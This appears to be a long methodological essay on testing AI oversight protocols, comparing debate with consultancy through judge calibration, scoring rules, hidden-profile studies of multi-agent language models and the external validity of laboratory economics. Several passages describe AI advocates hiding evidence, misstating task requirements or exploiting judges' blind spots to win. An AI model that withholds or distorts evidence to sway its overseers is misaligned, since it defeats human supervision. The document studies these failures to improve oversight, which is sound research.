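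Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge who wants the highest average payment does best by reporting honestly. But many people would accept a lower average in return for less risk. Suppose a judge earns $8 times one minus the squared error, and believes that A has probability 0.8. An honest report pays $7.68 if A is true and $2.88 if B is true. A judge who values money by its square root, a standard way to model moderate risk aversion, would do better by reporting about 0.74 instead of 0.8. The logarithmic score has the same problem, and its penalties can be infinite, so they would be impossible to collect.

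Hossain and Okui proposed a way around this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The score determines the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of the payment. Since the judge either wins the prize or doesn't, there is no safer middle amount to aim for, and a risk-averse judge should still want the highest chance of winning. These are the chances for a judge who believes that A has probability 0.8:

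| Report for A | Chance of the prize if A is true | Chance of the prize if B is true | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report is best, but only slightly. Reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance of winning the $8 prize by one percentage point, which costs 8 cents on average.

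Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this payment method with a question that required no calculation. They told participants the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it back. All participants read that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. When participants also saw the chances attached to each possible report, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they did not.

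Showing participants the numbers also moved their reports toward 0.5. Several explained that a report of 0.5 guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced the error rate to 32.5%, but leaving the numbers out still worked better. Only one of the 60 people who didn't see the numbers asked for the details afterward. In a replication report, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the shift toward the center.

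This could distort a comparison of protocols. Suppose every judge in the six-signal experiment counts signals, then reports a number a quarter of the way from their real belief to 0.5. Counting judges are already underconfident after a debate, so their error rises from 0.120 to 0.139. They are badly overconfident after a consultancy, so the same shift lowers their error from 0.318 to 0.275. Debate's advantage shrinks by about a third, even though the judges' beliefs haven't changed.

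The instructions should therefore say that honest reporting gives the best chance of the prize, and offer the formula to anyone who asks at the end. Paying for accuracy may not even be necessary. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods online with simply asking people what they thought, and found in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that the theoretically better methods didn't always produce better data.

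AI judges need a different approach. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a probability. It also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts and took the probability from how likely the model was to name each debater as the winner. The resulting probabilities were much better calibrated. Fine-tuning on human verdicts could also teach an AI judge people's mistakes, so a tester who wants to study the judge's own errors should run the original model as well.

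### Checking that the judge understood

Asking for a known probability also works as a comprehension check. Before any advocate speaks, the experimenter can tell the judge that A has probability 0.2 and ask how likely A is. The number shouldn't be 0.5, because a confused judge might give that answer by default. Some tolerance for errors is sensible, since even without the payment numbers, about one in five reports was wrong when the probability wasn't 0.5.

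The judge also has to know how advocates choose their evidence. To check this, a good question to ask judges is whether a consultant may leave out signals that favor the other side. It would be a mistake to ask what it means when a consultant shows two signals although the rules allow three, because the experiment is meant to test that inference. Even the simpler question could make judges more alert to missing signals, as Enke's reminder did.

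Practice rounds help judges learn the task, but showing judges their payoffs may make their reports less accurate. Danz and colleagues gave another group no payment numbers at the start, but showed them after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Experimenters should therefore tell judges after each practice round whether A or B was true, but not what their reports earned. They should also compare early rounds with late ones. If debate's advantage fades, the judges may be learning to discount one-sided evidence.

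### Wording and fresh numbers

An experimenter can describe the task in neutral terms, as states A and B with colored balls for signals, or as a realistic story about a machine with sensors. The story is easier to follow, but participants bring outside beliefs to it. Someone who thinks machines rarely fail may not accept that this one has a 50% chance of being faulty. Neutral wording avoids that problem, but it may prompt an AI judge to treat the task as a probability exercise and apply Bayes' rule, which it might not do in ordinary supervision. The experimenter can run the same draws with both wordings. A large difference in the results would mean that they depend on the wording as well as the protocol.

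AI models may also have memorized the answer. In a well-known textbook problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says a taxi was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41. If 40% of the taxis are blue and the witness is right 70% of the time, the answer becomes 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 0.61. A model that still answers 0.41 is repeating the memorized answer instead of solving the problem.

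Drawing new priors, reliabilities and numbers of signals for each experiment makes memorized answers much less useful. It also avoids two problems that Elasky and colleagues had with existing datasets. Their models already solved nearly every problem in several standard sets, including one of logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves. Scores that high leave no room for a protocol to help, whether or not they come from memorization. Other sets had too many wrong labels. With designed signals, a tester can make the task harder and compute the new answers exactly.

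### How many judges and how many rounds

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who misunderstands the task will probably get it wrong every time. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, the 60 people who saw the payment numbers gave ten reports each, for a total of 600. If the reports had been independent, the standard error of the 41.5% error rate would have been about 2 percentage points. The standard error that accounts for repeated answers from the same people was 4.2 points, so the 600 reports were about as informative as 138 independent ones.

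The same applies to AI judges. A thousand runs of one model on one draw give a precise estimate of how that model handles that draw, but provide little evidence about other draws and almost none about other models. Arcadia Alignment accounted for this dependence by resampling the questions first, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution. If leaving out one judge, draw or model changes the conclusion, the test included too few of whichever was left out.

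A standard rule for replications says how much larger the new sample should be. It multiplies the original sample by

$$\left(\frac{3.242}{z}\right)^2$$

where *z* is the original effect divided by its standard error. The 3.242 is the sum of 1.960, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 1.282, the extra distance that gives a 90% chance of crossing it. Since *z* grows with the square root of the sample size, the ratio has to be squared.

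Corgnet and colleagues used this rule when they replicated Plott and Sunder's markets. For the results on prices and profits they had *z* = 1.866, which gives a multiple of 3.02. A weaker result on who ended up holding the assets gave 3.79, so they collected four times the original data. (A *z* of 1.866 corresponds to the original p-value of 0.031 in a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, *z* would be 2.157 and the multiple only 2.26, so their choice was the cautious one.)

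If a pilot with 20 judges per group gave *z* = 1.866, the full experiment would need 61 per group. But the rule assumes that the pilot measured the true effect size, and researchers are more likely to continue after a pilot that happened to overstate it. If the true effect is half as large, 61 judges per group would detect it only about 37% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting it would require about 242 per group, 12 times as many as in the pilot.

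Designed signals let experimenters compare protocols with far less data. Experimenters normally score a judge against what turned out to be true, so luck affects every score, but with designed signals they can score against the full-information posterior instead. This removes most of the noise and leaves the average difference between protocols unchanged, because the part of the error that comes from chance is the same for both. With ideal judges, debate beats consultancy by only 0.024 in the six-signal example. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 320 matched draws when scoring against the truth, and fewer than 20 when scoring against the posterior. Experiments with real judges would need more draws because real judges are less consistent, but the reduction should still be large.

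### A specification for comparing debate with consultancy

Nobody appears to have run the following experiment. It uses the six signals, each 70% reliable, with even odds on A and B. The table gives the expected squared error in each group.

| What the judge sees | If all judges are ideal | If all judges count | If half do each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six signals, no advocate | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
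| Debate, up to three signals from each side | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.114 |
| Consultancy, up to three signals | 0.131 | 0.318 | 0.224 |
| Consultancy, up to six signals | 0.107 | 0.319 | 0.213 |

The group with no advocate shows how well people combine the signals when they see all of them. The experiment needs two consultancy groups because the judge can see up to six signals in a debate, and a consultant limited to three might do worse only because the judge sees fewer signals.

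| Part of the experiment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Advocates | Software that shows every favorable signal it has room for; AI advocates, prompted and then trained, in a second experiment |
| Draws | The same 12 random draws in every group, in random order; half the judges hear a consultant for A and half a consultant for B on each draw |
| Judges | Each judge joins one group at random, after a pilot with 20 per group |
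| Instructions | Judges learn the odds, the limit on signals and how advocates choose them, but not the payment formula |
| Payment | A chance at a fixed prize, based on squared error in one randomly chosen round |
| Main outcome | Each judge's average squared distance from the full-information posterior |
| Other outcomes | Accuracy, squared error against the true state, and the difference between early and late rounds |
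| Exclusions | Judges who miss two of three known probabilities by more than 0.05, or who still get the advocates' rule wrong on a second try |
| Technical failures | If a round fails in one group, drop that draw from every group |
| Analysis | One average per judge, with results both before and after exclusions |

Several of these rules have worked elsewhere. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared protocols only on questions that had valid results in all of them, which excluded less than 5% of any dataset. It also used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers run several tests. Arnesen and colleagues had debaters switch sides on each question because some answers are easier to defend. In their preregistered replication, Corgnet and colleagues chose an auctioneer who didn't know what prices the theory predicted. Whoever runs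 the sessions here should also not know the ideal answers.

A second experiment in which advocates also write arguments should include what Arnesen and colleagues call double consultancy. In this format, the judge reads arguments from a consultant for each side, but neither consultant sees the other's case. Their judges were right 75% of the time with double consultancy, 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and little came from rebuttal.

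The registered predictions should include the size of each difference. If half the judges count, debate should beat the six-signal consultancy by about 0.10. Raising the consultant's limit from three signals to six should help only judges who notice what is missing. The plan should also name a result that would be evidence against debate, such as an advantage of less than 0.05 over the six-signal consultancy. The calculation predicts an advantage of about 0.05 if only a quarter of the judges count.

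## Finding where the information was lost

Suppose the judges' errors after a debate were much larger than the full-information posterior allows. Communication loss is the part of the shortfall that arose before the evidence reached the judge, and judgment loss is the part that arose afterward. Communication loss may occur because the advocates left out evidence they could have sent, or because the rules gave them no way to send it. Chu and Shen separated these failures in their November 2026 experiments by comparing language models with exact Bayesian answers and recording which facts reached the model that made the final forecast.

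### Two honest reports of 50%

In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. All four combinations are equally likely. As with the pump's two valves, each agent honestly reports a 50% chance that the connectors match, whatever it sees. The final reader therefore learns nothing from the reports, although knowing both connector types would settle the question.

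Chu and Shen measure this kind of failure with the reporting loss:

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

Here $U$ is all the agents' private evidence, and $P^*$ is the set of probabilities they would report if they made no mistakes. $R^*(X)$ is the lowest expected logarithmic loss a perfect reasoner could reach given $X$ and the public information. For the connectors, $R^*(P^*)$ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and $R^*(U)$ is 0, so the reports lose everything the private evidence adds about the answer. A tester can calculate this difference before running any model. More capable agents can't reduce it, because the formula already assumes their reports are perfect.

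In other tasks, the reader can recover the ideal answer from the agents' reported probabilities alone. In Chu and Shen's machine task, the sensors err independently, so the reader can multiply the three agents' reported odds together, then divide twice by the odds given the inspection alone. The division is needed because all three agents saw the same inspection, which would otherwise be counted three times.

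Suppose the inspection puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1, and the sensors, each 70% reliable, read "faulty", "faulty" and "sound". The agents report odds of 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7, which multiply to 63 to 1. Dividing by 3² gives 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875, the same answer someone who had seen all the evidence would reach. Without that division, the probability would be 0.984. Chu and Shen applied this rule to reports from two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and recovered the ideal answer for all 32 patterns of evidence.

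They then made the connector task harder by adding capacity and temperature requirements. Pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a reader who received the underlying specifications was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the 16 errors came from the format.

In another task, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss from sending probabilities instead of facts was always within 0.020 of the prediction. The smaller model's loss was often much further from the prediction, because the model made mistakes in its own probabilities and also when it had all the facts. The formula gives the loss due to the format, but it predicts a model's results only if the model makes few other errors.

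### Evidence that nobody sent

In a third task, one agent has a manual showing which of 16 or 64 error codes require service, and another agent knows which code has come up. Their messages can total at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When software sent rows of the manual in order until it reached the limit, seven rows fit. They included the row for the current code in 29 of 100 cases, and the larger of the two Qwen models, guessing in many of the others, was right in 74. When the agent with the code sent the first message, the agent with the manual could reply with the row for that code, and both models were right in all 100 cases.

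Asking first helped only because the messages were wordy. The whole manual fit into 64 tokens in a more compact notation, and the larger model then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without any exchange. A tester who finds that cross-examination improves a debate should therefore check whether a longer or denser opening statement would have done the same.

When agents took turns discussing the orders and deliveries, the two Qwen models made 17 errors between them. The message records also showed that these errors came from missing facts, though someone who looked only at accuracy could easily have concluded that discussion had confused the models. In every case, the reader lacked a fact it needed, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The first speaker had three relevant facts, but the rules for splitting the space gave it 21 tokens and advised it to send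 at most two facts.

Gemma, a smaller model from another family, often failed to ask its question, leaving out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It answered correctly 35 times, compared with 37 when software sent as many rows as would fit. It was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row arrived.

### A complete message that the reader got wrong

With 1,024 error codes, the compact manual still fitted into 256 tokens. In 25 cases, the larger Qwen model received the whole manual and the error code, and it answered 22 correctly. No evidence was missing, so the three errors were judgment loss. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with eight times as much room for reasoning, the model answered all 25 correctly. The sample is small, but the rerun suggests a simple fix that a tester would never have found by changing the messages.

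All of Chu and Shen's agents work toward a correct forecast, and they can't alter the facts they select because software copies them. Nobody appears to have run adversarial versions of these tasks, and the results could be very different. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* describes models competing over whether an AI's answer contained an error. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. For four of six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that emphasizes catching errors.

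Even when no evidence is forged, debaters' wish to win can cause communication loss that cooperating debaters would avoid. In the six-signal debate with a limit of two signals each, an ideal judge's squared error is 0.153, compared with 0.107 if there were no communication loss. Cooperating debaters could reach 0.107 by agreeing on a code. For example, showing four signals for A and none for B could mean that exactly four of the six favor A, showing three and none could mean that five do, and showing two and none could mean that all six do. Other combinations would cover the remaining draws. Since the format allows such a code, the whole loss comes from the debaters' incentives. A tester can check for this kind of loss by repeating the same draws with debaters who earn more when the judge is accurate.

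### Facts that only one member knows

People often leave evidence out of a discussion even when they have nothing to gain by it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every student read all of these points, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

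In 38 other groups, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. The groups could have compiled the full list by talking, and the instructions warned students that others might have different information. Only 18% of the groups chose A. In the groups where the facts were arranged to favor candidate B, discussion made students' choices worse, raising individual support for B from 61% to 75%.

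Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups picked the worse option most of the time even when their members wanted the same thing and earned money for a good choice. Repetition may be part of the reason. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, groups are more likely to mention and repeat arguments that everyone already knows, and people don't correct for the repetition.

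Language models do much the same. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must decide where to go in a disaster, and one option is across a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups with scattered facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

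To find out whether the groups failed to share the facts or to use them, Li and colleagues forced every agent to reveal everything in the first round. These are the results on 18 of the tasks:

| How the group communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share a few facts and question the leading option, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
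| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could use the facts once they had them, so nearly all the loss was in communication. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only from 23% to 47% on three tasks.

On the same three tasks, instructing one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. This is some evidence that disagreement doesn't reliably bring out hidden facts, although a dissenter in a group is quite different from a debater before a judge.

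HiddenBench can't replace designed signals, because nobody can compute how strongly its facts support an answer. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. It's therefore unclear how many of the single agents' errors were real mistakes. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may share more information.

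### How people depart from Bayes' rule

When the evidence does reach the judge, the judge's answers can show what went wrong. Economists often use a model by David Grether, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also uses to imitate human mistakes:

$$\ln(\text{reported odds}) = \alpha \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \beta \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

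The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. A judge who follows Bayes' rule has *α* = *β* = 1. If *β* is below 1, the judge underweights the evidence, and if *α* is below 1, the judge underweights the prior.

**Too little updating.** In a demonstration from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described a bag equally likely to contain 70% red chips or 70% blue ones. Someone draws eight red chips and four blue, putting each back before the next draw. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then 0.97, but people typically say 0.7 to 0.8. An answer of 0.75 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.32.

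Too little updating is one of the more reliable findings in this field, but it isn't always a failure of reasoning. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that people update too little if they suspect the evidence is less informative than stated, though other kinds of distrust can make them overreact to surprises. A judge who reasons perfectly but suspects a 70% sensor is right only 60% of the time has a *β* of 0.48. Judges who move their reports toward 0.5 because of how the experimenter explained the payment would also seem to update too little. The tester can tell some of these cases apart by asking judges how reliable they think a signal is.

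**Neglect of base rates.** In the textbook taxi problem, the correct probability is 0.41, but the most common answer in early experiments was 0.80, the witness's reliability. That answer ignores how rare blue taxis are, which corresponds to *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. An experiment with even prior odds can't detect this mistake, because the logarithm of the prior odds is 0 and *α* drops out of the equation. The proposed comparison of debate and consultancy has even odds, so it would need some draws with an uneven prior to test for base-rate neglect.

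A tester shouldn't borrow *α* and *β* from other experiments. Bordalo et al., in *How People Use Statistics*, point out that people react too little to evidence in some problems and too much in others, and that their mistakes change even between versions of the same problem.

**Counting related reports as independent.** Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate a number from several computer-generated estimates. Some participants saw each estimate separately. Others saw the first one alone and each of the rest averaged with the first. Suppose the estimates are 100, 60, 60 and 60, so the best answer is their average, 70. The second group sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. They can work out the original estimates from these numbers, but someone who averages what they see will answer 85, because they have counted the 100 several times.

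Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is the best answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. Higher stakes barely lowered the median (to 0.65), but a simpler version of the task lowered it to 0. People can apparently correct for overlap when there is little else to keep track of. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly related signals but overcorrected for weakly related ones, giving them too little.

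This error could matter a lot for supervising AI research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who combine many AI-written papers into one assessment can reach a wrong conclusion if they misjudge how the papers' uncertainties are related, even when every paper is correct.

### Language models that count too much or too little

Some recent models combine related reports almost perfectly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden state, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt explained exactly how errors within a source were related. If those errors are independent, three agreeing reports are worth three. If the reports are copies, they are worth one. The table shows how much weight models gave to three agreeing reports at two levels in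 between:

| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 counted too much, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. Both ran without the extended reasoning that the two accurate models used, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

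Shao and colleagues then tried to correct this by telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their error, measured as the average squared distance from the exact posterior, rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were copies. A tester should therefore find out how a judge makes mistakes before trying to correct them, and shouldn't assume that a correction worked because the judge followed it.

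### Matching the losses to their causes

A judge may also overlook one particular signal. To detect this, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better an ideal reasoner would do with both the judge's answers and the signal than with the answers alone. Suppose a judge sees two independent readings, each 70% reliable, and uses only the first. The judge's squared error is 0.210. Adding the second reading to the judge's answers would lower the error to 0.181, while adding the first would change nothing, which shows that the judge ignored the second reading.

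Guo and colleagues applied this to people trying to spot faked videos. Of seven features, a flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for an AI detector. Showing people the detector's prediction reduced the unused value, but they still made much worse use of that feature than the detector did.

Several causes can produce the same pattern of losses, so each change in the last column of this table tests the suspected cause and may also fix the problem. Most of these tests have not yet been run with advocates and a judge.

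| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal judge would do badly even if the advocates used the format perfectly | The format can't carry the evidence | Let advocates send facts instead of probabilities, or let the judge ask first |
| The transcript lacks important signals, but not when advocates earn more for an accurate judge | Advocates hide evidence | Give the opponent the same signals, or say that they exist |
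| The transcript lacks important signals even when advocates want the judge to be accurate | Advocates overlook evidence or run out of room | Have them list their facts before arguing, or change the limits |
| The judge does badly even with every signal in view | The judge can't combine the signals | Allow more reasoning or a calculator |
| The judge does well with every signal in view but badly with an equally informative transcript | The judge misses what the advocates left out, or their arguments mislead | Repeat the rule for choosing signals, or remove the arguments |
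| Reports are too close to the prior (*β* below 1) | Too little updating, distrust of the odds or confusion about payment | Ask how reliable the signals are, and leave out the payment formula |
| Reports hardly change when the prior does (*α* near 0) | Neglect of base rates | Repeat the prior just before the judge answers |
| The judge is overconfident only when reports share a source | Double counting | Show where each report came from, or remove copies |
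| Errors favor the judge's first answer | Confirmation bias | Don't ask for an answer before the debate |

### Is Bayes' rule too strict?

The tester needs the ideal posterior only as a ceiling on a judge's performance. Using it to describe how judges think or to set a pass mark would be unfair, because people don't multiply likelihood ratios in their heads while they read a debate. As Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the value of information limits what anyone can gain from a signal, however imperfectly they reason.

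Testers can add a more realistic standard by measuring the same judges' error when they see every signal directly. For example, the ideal error might be 0.107, while the judges' error is 0.130 when they see all the signals and 0.180 after a debate. About a third of the gap between the post-debate error and the ideal is then due to the difficulty judges have with the task even when they see everything. A better protocol might eliminate the rest, or more if its arguments also help judges reason.

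The objection is stronger when judges don't know the odds. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studies people who receive AI recommendations without knowing the process that generates them, and notes that the right Bayesian benchmark isn't obvious. The benchmark is also unclear when nobody tells judges how an advocate chooses its evidence, because two careful judges could reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

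The ceiling is also a poor basis for choosing a protocol, because debate and consultancy can have the same ceiling even when a judge who only counts signals does far worse with consultancy. The choice should depend on the errors of judges like those who will supervise.

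## How well laboratory results in economics have carried over

An experiment can measure its own judges' errors precisely and still poorly predict the errors of the judges who will supervise real AI systems. The problem is external validity, the extent to which a result holds for people, systems, tasks and stakes other than those tested. Economists have argued about it for decades, and their record is a reasonable starting point for deciding how far to trust an oversight experiment.

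### Getting the same result twice

A result that doesn't hold up in a second laboratory is unlikely to hold up anywhere else. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated all 18 laboratory experiments comparing separate groups of people that two leading economics journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They picked the most important significant finding from each paper, posted their plan in advance and recruited enough participants for an average 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They found a significant effect in the same direction in 11 of the 18 (61%). If all the original effects had been real and correctly measured, they would have expected 16 or 17.

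The effects in the replications also averaged 66% of their original size. That shrinkage could by itself account for the failures, because if every effect were real but only 66% as large as first reported, about 60% of these replications should have succeeded. But the shrinkage was uneven, and four of the effects were close to zero. If those four were exactly zero, the other 14 kept about 85% of their original size on average, so cutting every published effect by a third would underestimate most of them and greatly overestimate a few.

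The original p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect) partly predicted whether a finding would replicate. Seven of the eight findings with a p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with four of the other ten. The Plott and Sunder market results that Corgnet and colleagues failed to reproduce had p-values of 0.031 and 0.048.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in a much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tried to replicate claims from 164 papers and succeeded for 49% of them. In economics and finance, they succeeded for 42.5% of 24 papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.28 in the original studies to 0.13 in the replications. These papers weren't all laboratory studies, and with so few of them the gap between 42.5% and 61% could easily be chance. In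 about 10% of the papers across all fields, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction, which is more troubling for anyone who only wants to know which of two procedures is better.

Reanalyzing the same data doesn't produce this kind of shrinkage. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports robustness checks on published estimates. Of the significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. Effects shrink mostly in new data, as one would expect if journals favor results that were large partly by luck. An experimenter who expects an effect to shrink to 66% of its published size needs about 2.3 times as many participants to detect it.

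### What changes outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that even a reliable result can mislead, because people may behave differently when they leave the laboratory. They write the value that a person gets from an action *a* as

$$U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)$$

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The moral part depends on the stakes *v*, the social norms against the action *n* and how closely others are watching *s*. People give up some money to avoid doing something they consider wrong, and they give up more when someone is watching. In a laboratory, someone always is. The stakes are also usually small, and the participants are volunteers who may be keen to cooperate with the experimenter.

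The most convincing evidence comes from dealers in sports cards. In an experiment by List, a buyer offered a price and the dealer chose the quality of the goods. Nothing stopped the dealer from taking a high price for poor goods. In the laboratory, dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, both in an abstract version of the game and when they sold real baseball cards, whose flaws an untrained buyer can hardly see.

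List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers that they were in an experiment. Buyers who offered more got cards that were little or no better, unless someone could verify the card's quality and the buyer might come back. List had also used experienced dealers and real cards in the laboratory, so the difference between the two settings is hard to attribute to student subjects or artificial tasks.

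The evidence on other factors is weaker. When experimenters raised the amount that people could share with a stranger from $10 to $100, the median gift fell from 40% of the money to 20%, but another experiment found no visible difference between $10 and $40. Hiding people's choices from the experimenter cut the share who gave away at least $3 out of $10 from 46% to 16%, though other data cast doubt on that result. Dealers who had declined to come to the laboratory were less generous at the card show than those who had accepted, but there were too few of them to be sure.

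Nearly all of this evidence concerns generosity. Where no option seems wrong, as in a choice between a stock fund and a bond fund, the moral term drops out of the model, which then predicts that people maximize their wealth. A judge estimating a probability is close to that case, but a person whom the experimenter has asked to defend a false answer is not. That person may mislead the judge less than someone with a real interest in the outcome would.

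### The reply, and Plott's argument

In a reply to Levitt and List, the economist Colin Camerer argued that these differences matter less than they had suggested, and that an experimenter who worries about one of them can usually change it. According to Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, he also saw no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a particular setting had failed to carry over to it. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, responded that strong conclusions would require more field experiments connecting the laboratory with the settings of interest. If they are right, the lack of known failures is weak evidence that results carry over, because few people have looked for failures.

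Camerer also thought that external validity is crucial for an experiment meant to guide policy but irrelevant for one meant to test a general principle. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree, since a general principle has to apply in other places with similar features. Charles Plott made a related argument in 1982. He pointed out that laboratory markets are real markets, in which people trade for real money. A general theory of markets must therefore hold in these simple ones too, such as a market with twelve traders and one asset.

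Plott's argument is a good defense of simple experiments, but it is much stronger for failures than for successes. If debate helps judges whatever the evidence looks like, it should help when the evidence is six colored balls, so a clear failure there would refute the general claim. A success there would not show whether debate also helps when the evidence is a hundred thousand lines of code.

### Students and professionals

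Most participants in these experiments are students, which raises the concern that professionals would do better. Kessler and Vesterlund cite Guillaume Fréchette's review of 13 studies that allow a comparison of professionals and students in standard laboratory games. The professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts in only one of those studies.

Professionals do sometimes behave differently from students, though. Levitt and List describe an experiment in which Costa Rican chief executives were considerably more trusting than Costa Rican students, and also more trustworthy. The executives may also behave this way at work, or they may have cared more than the students about how they came across, or the sums may have been too small to matter to them.

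The sports-card dealers behaved much like students when they were in the laboratory, but were much less generous at the card show. *Field Experiments*, an overview of research in natural settings, concludes that for many laboratory games a representative environment matters more than representative participants. If that holds for oversight, giving ordinary judges a realistic task may make an experiment more realistic than recruiting professional auditors as judges would.

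### Direction or size

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that much of this dispute is about the wrong standard. Few experimenters expect the size of a laboratory effect to hold elsewhere, but most expect its direction to. To show how much less this requires, they use a framework in which an outcome *Y* depends on everything that could affect it:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

Suppose the experimenter varies $X_1$. The size of the effect carries over only if *Y* changes linearly with $X_1$ and the effect of $X_1$ doesn't depend on any of the other variables. The direction carries over as long as *Y* keeps moving in one direction as $X_1$ rises and the other variables don't reverse that direction.

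The six-signal calculation fits this pattern. Debate beat consultancy for both kinds of judge, but its advantage was about eight times as large for the judge who only counted signals. Someone who tested only one kind of judge would correctly predict which protocol is better for the other kind, but would badly misjudge the size of the advantage.

Kessler and Vesterlund use the winner's curse as an example. Several bidders estimate the value of the same object, such as an oil field, and the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated it. Bidders who forget this pay too much. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue, while giving everyone public information about the object's value lowered it. Kessler and Vesterlund expect both effects among oil executives too, because more bidders still means more people who might forget, and public information still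 helps those who do. The size of the effects would probably differ.

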